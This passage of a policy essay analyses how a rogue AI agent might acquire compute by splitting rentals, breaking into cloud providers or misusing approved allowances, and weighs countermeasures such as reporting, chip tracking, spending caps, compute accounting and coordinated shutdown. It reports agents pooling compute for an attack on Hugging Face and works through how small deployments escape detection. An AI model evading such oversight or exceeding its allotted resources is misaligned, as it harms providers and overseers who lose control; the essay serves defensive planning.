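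| Copies of Kimi K3 | 312 | None, unless groups of four servers have fast links |
| Loss if one seller cancels | All 10,000 chips | 8 chips |

A single large contract is easy to regulate because the seller and its bank already look closely at the customer. A legal duty to report contracts for more than, say, 1,000 H100s would affect few customers and require little new information.

Renting separate servers avoids nearly all of this attention, but the hardware is less useful to the agent, especially for training. If the agent rented B300 servers, it could at least run a copy of K3 on each one, but each server would cost two and a half times as much.

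Separate rentals also give sellers more chances to notice something. If each has an independent probability *p* of raising suspicion, the probability that at least one of the 1,250 does is

1 − (1 − p)^1,250

Suppose an agent gets 10,000 chips through 1,250 separate rentals, and sellers independently flag each rental with probability *p*. The chance that they flag at least one is about 71% at *p* = 0.1%, and at 1% it is almost certain. But even at 1%, sellers would flag only 12 or 13 rentals on average. If each seller just closes the flagged account, the agent loses about 100 chips. Checks that catch so few rentals can therefore limit a large agent only if somebody uses the first discovery to find the rest.

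False alarms make that harder. Suppose the agent makes 1,250 small rentals and honest customers make 100,000, and a better check flags 20% of the agent's rentals but only 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 250 of the agent's rentals and 1,000 honest ones, so four out of five investigations would be into honest customers. That might be acceptable if an investigation means a phone call, but not if it means switching off the customer's servers.

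### Why nobody adds up the rentals

No provider can see what its customers rent elsewhere. Providers have commercial reasons not to share customer lists, and competition and privacy law limit what they could share. Their records are also hard to combine. One company bills by the chip and another by the server, a customer may appear under the name of a subsidiary, and for some chips only a reseller knows who the final user is. Providers in different countries also answer to different regulators.

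Banking offers a partial model. American banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, which can combine reports from different banks without the banks seeing each other's. A compute agency could combine reports of rentals from different providers in the same way. The November rule already combines some sites, because its threshold applies to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one. But it doesn't add up a customer's purchases from unrelated companies.

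The number of reports might be manageable. If 1% of the running stock is free for short-term rental, as in the earlier illustration, the whole market is only 15,000 to 20,000 eight-chip H100 servers, and 1,250 of them would be a large enough share to look for. Recognizing that the same party is renting all 1,250 would be harder. The reports would have to include information that links the rentals, such as the person behind the accounts or the source of the money. Without identity checks, reporting would mostly produce a long list of small customers.

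### Tracking the chips

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip, from manufacture through each resale to disposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend something close to this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare AI chips to uranium, which governments track because nuclear weapons require fissile material. They want states to monitor chip shipments, keep inventories and add location features to chips. They regard adding those features as the tractable part. Enforcing the controls, passing warnings to allies and verifying that owners have scrapped their old chips are harder because each requires continuing cooperation between countries.

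The US government set a small precedent in October 2024, when BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created an approval for trusted data centers abroad. These data centers have to report twice a year which chips they have received and how they are using their compute, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Two reports a year are enough to find a missing shipment, but far too few to catch an agent that is copying itself, because the lineage of K3 copies described above would fill 10,000 H100s in less than the time between reports.

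The Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of exported chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The time a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers from the server.

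The industry disagrees about whether this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to questions about it. Foster has a stake in the bill, but the engineering he describes is fairly modest, and the bill doesn't depend on it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that periodic inspections could cover data centers with no internet connection.

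The bill could soon become law. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. One of the other two chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

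Location checks would help most against smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up 1.5% to 8% of all the compute sold by the end of 2025, so tracking could affect a very large amount of compute. It would also make it harder for a state to build up a hidden cluster for an AI. But it would hardly affect a rogue agent that rents chips, because the chips would be where their owner says they are, and neither a registry nor a location signal shows who is using them.

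### Security standards for providers

Better security at neoclouds would do more to limit a rogue agent than most of the measures above, because breaking into them is the only way an agent with no money could get 10,000 H100e within weeks. A low-cost standard requiring providers to isolate customers from one another, fix known flaws promptly and accept outside tests would have caught many of the simple faults SemiAnalysis found.

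Some rules of this kind exist. Under US regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company seeking approval for trusted data centers needs a credible plan for physical, cyber and personnel security or a record of meeting such standards. The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, requires medium-sized and large cloud and data center companies to manage security risks and to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. These rules aren't specific to AI chips, and NIS2 generally doesn't cover the smallest cloud companies.

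Customers and lenders could set some of the standards for compute providers, instead of governments. AI companies rent a great deal of compute from neoclouds and could refuse to sign with a provider that failed an independent test. Lenders could likewise refuse to finance new chips for that provider. This would work fastest at the largest neoclouds, since a small provider that sells to hobbyists may never deal with such a customer or lender.

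Even if a compute provider meets a security standard, an intruder can still break in through an unknown software flaw, and future AI agents may be good at finding such flaws. Security standards also don't stop an AI agent from acquiring compute by paying for it.

### Spending limits and a responsible person

An agent whose employer has given it access to money or machines can acquire compute without breaking into any systems. The employer can limit how much compute the agent may use, require a person to approve anything above that limit, and name someone who is responsible for what the agent does.

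A limit on an AI agent's computing power works best when it applies before a machine starts. AWS's billing data can be a day late, so a cap on the monthly bill may only alert the owner after the money is spent. In a day, an agent allowed to run 100 H100s at $3 an hour each could spend $7,200, and one allowed to run 10,000 could spend $720,000. A cap on the number of chips running at once blocks the excess immediately.

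Reviewing requests takes time, and people tend to stop reading them when they are nearly always reasonable. A company might sensibly let an agent start one server without approval, but require an employee's approval for ten and two managers' approval for a thousand. These thresholds would have to apply to the combined total for all of the company's agents, because otherwise a hundred agents could start a hundred servers without approval.

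A law could also require a named person for any AI agent that rents compute, whether or not an employer is involved. This would fit the approach favored by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which legal rules for AI agents follow the spirit of existing law. Contract law usually treats the person or company, rather than the agent, as the customer already. The law would add a duty to stay reachable, and a provider with a question about an agent could suspend it if nobody answered within a reasonable time.

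Requiring a responsible person on file for each agent would address the "launch-and-detach" design described in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, in which an agent pays its own costs after its developer loses interest or disappears. Under this requirement, the developer couldn't legally abandon the agent. But an agent that escaped from a laboratory has no responsible person, and anyone who knowingly rents servers for it may lie. The requirement would make that person liable but wouldn't reveal the lie.

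### Accounting for compute inside AI companies

AI companies need a different kind of control, because their agents can reach chips that nobody has to sell them. A company could regularly compare the hours its chips were available with the hours its records explain:

unexplained hours = available hours − approved jobs − idle time − maintenance

A company with a million H100e has 24 million H100e-hours to account for each day. If its records are accurate to within 1%, the use of up to 10,000 H100e could go unexplained. At 0.1%, the figure could still be 1,000. One copy of K3 running on 32 H100s would use about 0.003% of the total, far below the margin of error of any plausible records.

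Compute accounting can therefore rule out a large secret deployment but not a small one, and METR's findings suggested that small deployments were the realistic danger in early 2026. To detect those, a company needs to keep records of individual processes and monitor what its agents do. It should also compare records kept by different teams, such as electricity use and the job scheduler's logs, so that it doesn't rely on a single record that could be mistaken or falsified.

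The bigger gap is that agents can use approved compute hours for other purposes. OpenAI had assigned compute to every agent in the Hugging Face incident, so its compute accounts could have balanced even while the agents pooled their allowances for an attack. Accounts have to record what each job was for, and someone has to check occasionally that the job did what was recorded.

Companies have good reason to do most of this anyway, since they are short of chips and waste is expensive, but it is unclear whether outsiders will see the results. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and its standards for internal controls would be a natural place to require an outside audit of compute. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the Hugging Face incident by seeking new language on containment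 in that proposed law.

### Shutting an agent down across providers

A single provider can shut down every copy of an agent on its own machines, but the agent survives if copies keep running elsewhere. Providers could prepare for a joint shutdown by agreeing on whom to call at each company, how to describe an agent so that others can recognize it, how much evidence justifies a shutdown, and who may order one.

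In the growth model, the number of providers that would have to take part depends on how often they act. Suppose an agent that doubles about every two weeks, as in the earlier example, has equal numbers of copies at 34 providers, and the survivors spread out evenly again after each shutdown. If providers shut down its copies together once every 30 days, 27 of the 34 have to participate to stop the agent from growing. If they do so every week, 11 are enough. A small group of providers that reacts quickly could therefore achieve more than a nearly universal one that takes a month to act. However, the 11 would only hold the agent's numbers steady. Removing it would require all 34, or a way to stop it from renting again.

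Delay also helps the agent. At the same rates, it grows by about 42% in a week, which is how long it took OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible for the attack after Hugging Face discovered it. A standing arrangement between AI developers and the companies that host their models and data might have reduced that week to a day.

Cutting off an agent's money would help only in some cases. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. However, issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze coins at a particular address, and exchanges can refuse to convert stolen money. Neither measure would stop an agent that holds Bitcoin and finds sellers who accept it directly.

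The main risk is a mistake. A false alarm that spreads to 34 providers could destroy a business in an afternoon, rather than just interrupting its service at one provider. The agreement should therefore let providers pause a customer's machines before deleting anything, and give the customer a quick way to show that a person is in charge. The procedure would also attract intruders, since a forged request could shut down a competitor or a hospital. Having each provider verify requests and act on its own machines is safer than building one switch that works everywhere.

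Some machines would stay out of reach of these policies, including those in countries that refuse to cooperate and those that private owners run themselves. This may matter little for an agent that needs thousands of AI chips, because few such owners have that many. But an agent that needs only one good server could keep running on one of these machines.

### Objections

Privacy is a serious concern because people use rented chips for medical data, unpublished research and political work. A provider can limit the loss of privacy by reporting only the customer's identity, the number of chips and the dates, without looking at what the customer runs. But a government could still use a central record of who rents AI chips to decide which companies and activists to watch, and hackers would want to steal it. Recent breaches at companies that rent out chips suggest they might succeed. These risks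 are a good reason to keep reporting thresholds high and delete old records, but a much weaker reason to oppose identity checks whose results stay with the seller.

Small providers also have reason to complain, because the cost of compliance doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's size. A provider with 500 H100s, all rented at $3 an hour, takes in about $13 million a year. A single compliance employee at $150,000 a year would cost more than 1% of that. At the same prices, a company the size of CoreWeave could hire a hundred such people for less than 0.1% of its revenue. Governments could reduce the burden by letting small providers use a shared identity service and by exempting small orders from reports. Exempting the small providers themselves would be worse, since some of them have hundreds of chips and weak security.

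If only one country makes rules, customers may rent computing power elsewhere. Identity checks are especially easy to avoid this way, because a customer in Texas can use a server in another country with hardly any delay. Rules that apply to chips wherever they are located are harder to avoid. The November rule covers American chips in data centers anywhere outside the US, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Only a government with that much influence over the chip supply could make such threats, and even the US has had trouble using its influence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system. Four months later, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.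 A worldwide system to catch rogue agents would probably meet even more resistance, because fewer governments consider rogue agents an urgent problem.

Regulation also risks giving more power to the largest cloud companies. These companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and expensive rules would push some of their small competitors out of business. A market with five sellers would be easier to monitor and to shut down in an emergency, but customers would have no alternative if all five raised prices or refused to serve them. A government that wanted to silence a company would also need to pressure only five providers. Easier monitoring is too small a benefit to justify these risks. Regulators should judge a security standard partly by whether a competent small company can meet it, and customers who lose access should be able to appeal to someone other than their provider.

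Falling compute needs may be the hardest objection to answer. Puri notes that GPT-4 cost $120 per million tokens of output in early 2023, while GPT-4.1, which performs comparably on many benchmarks, later cost about a fifteenth of that. Export controls don't cover the chips in the MacBooks Puri examined. If the same work needs ten times less compute each year, an operation that meets a 760-chip threshold today will need only 76 chips next year and fall below it.

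This argument is right about harms that already need little compute. Rules on data centers will not stop a fraud that runs on a laptop, so defenders will have to deal with the fraud itself. The argument is much weaker when applied to competition for power, because everyone else's compute becomes more productive too. An agent that can do more with 76 chips still faces companies with millions. Fixed thresholds can also become too broad, covering more ordinary customers as the world's stock of compute grows. Regulators will probably have to revise them every year or two, raising any threshold meant to find unusually large holdings and accepting that small ones will escape it.

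### What would be useful even without rogue agents

Most of these measures would be useful even if rogue agents never manage to pay for much compute. Security standards for providers would be the most useful, because criminals and spies already break into cloud companies and the same standards would help keep them out.

Spending limits and internal accounting of compute use would soon save money. A firm budget cap on Amazon's failed coding project would have been worthwhile even though no AI was trying to acquire resources. An AI developer short of chips also wants to know how its chip-hours are used, regardless of whether an employee or an AI agent is wasting them.

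Identity checks, registries and location checks are mainly meant to enforce export controls, though Hendrycks and colleagues also want them to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. How valuable these measures seem depends mainly on whether one believes that export controls work and are worthwhile. Someone who thinks export controls only encourage China to build its own chips would not be persuaded by the small additional protection these measures offer against rogue agents.

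Reports on every eight-chip rental are much harder to justify for purposes other than limiting AI's access to compute. Most human misuse needs less compute than that, and export-control agencies care about larger amounts. Governments could first require reports only on contracts above about 1,000 H100s and see whether identity checks and better security are enough for smaller ones.

Procedures for shutting down an AI's computing would also help against botnets and thieves who run up bills on stolen accounts, because providers could use the same contacts and rules. Regular use would be the best way to find out whether the procedures work. The simplest version is a list of people who can be reached at night, which providers could start compiling without waiting for a government.
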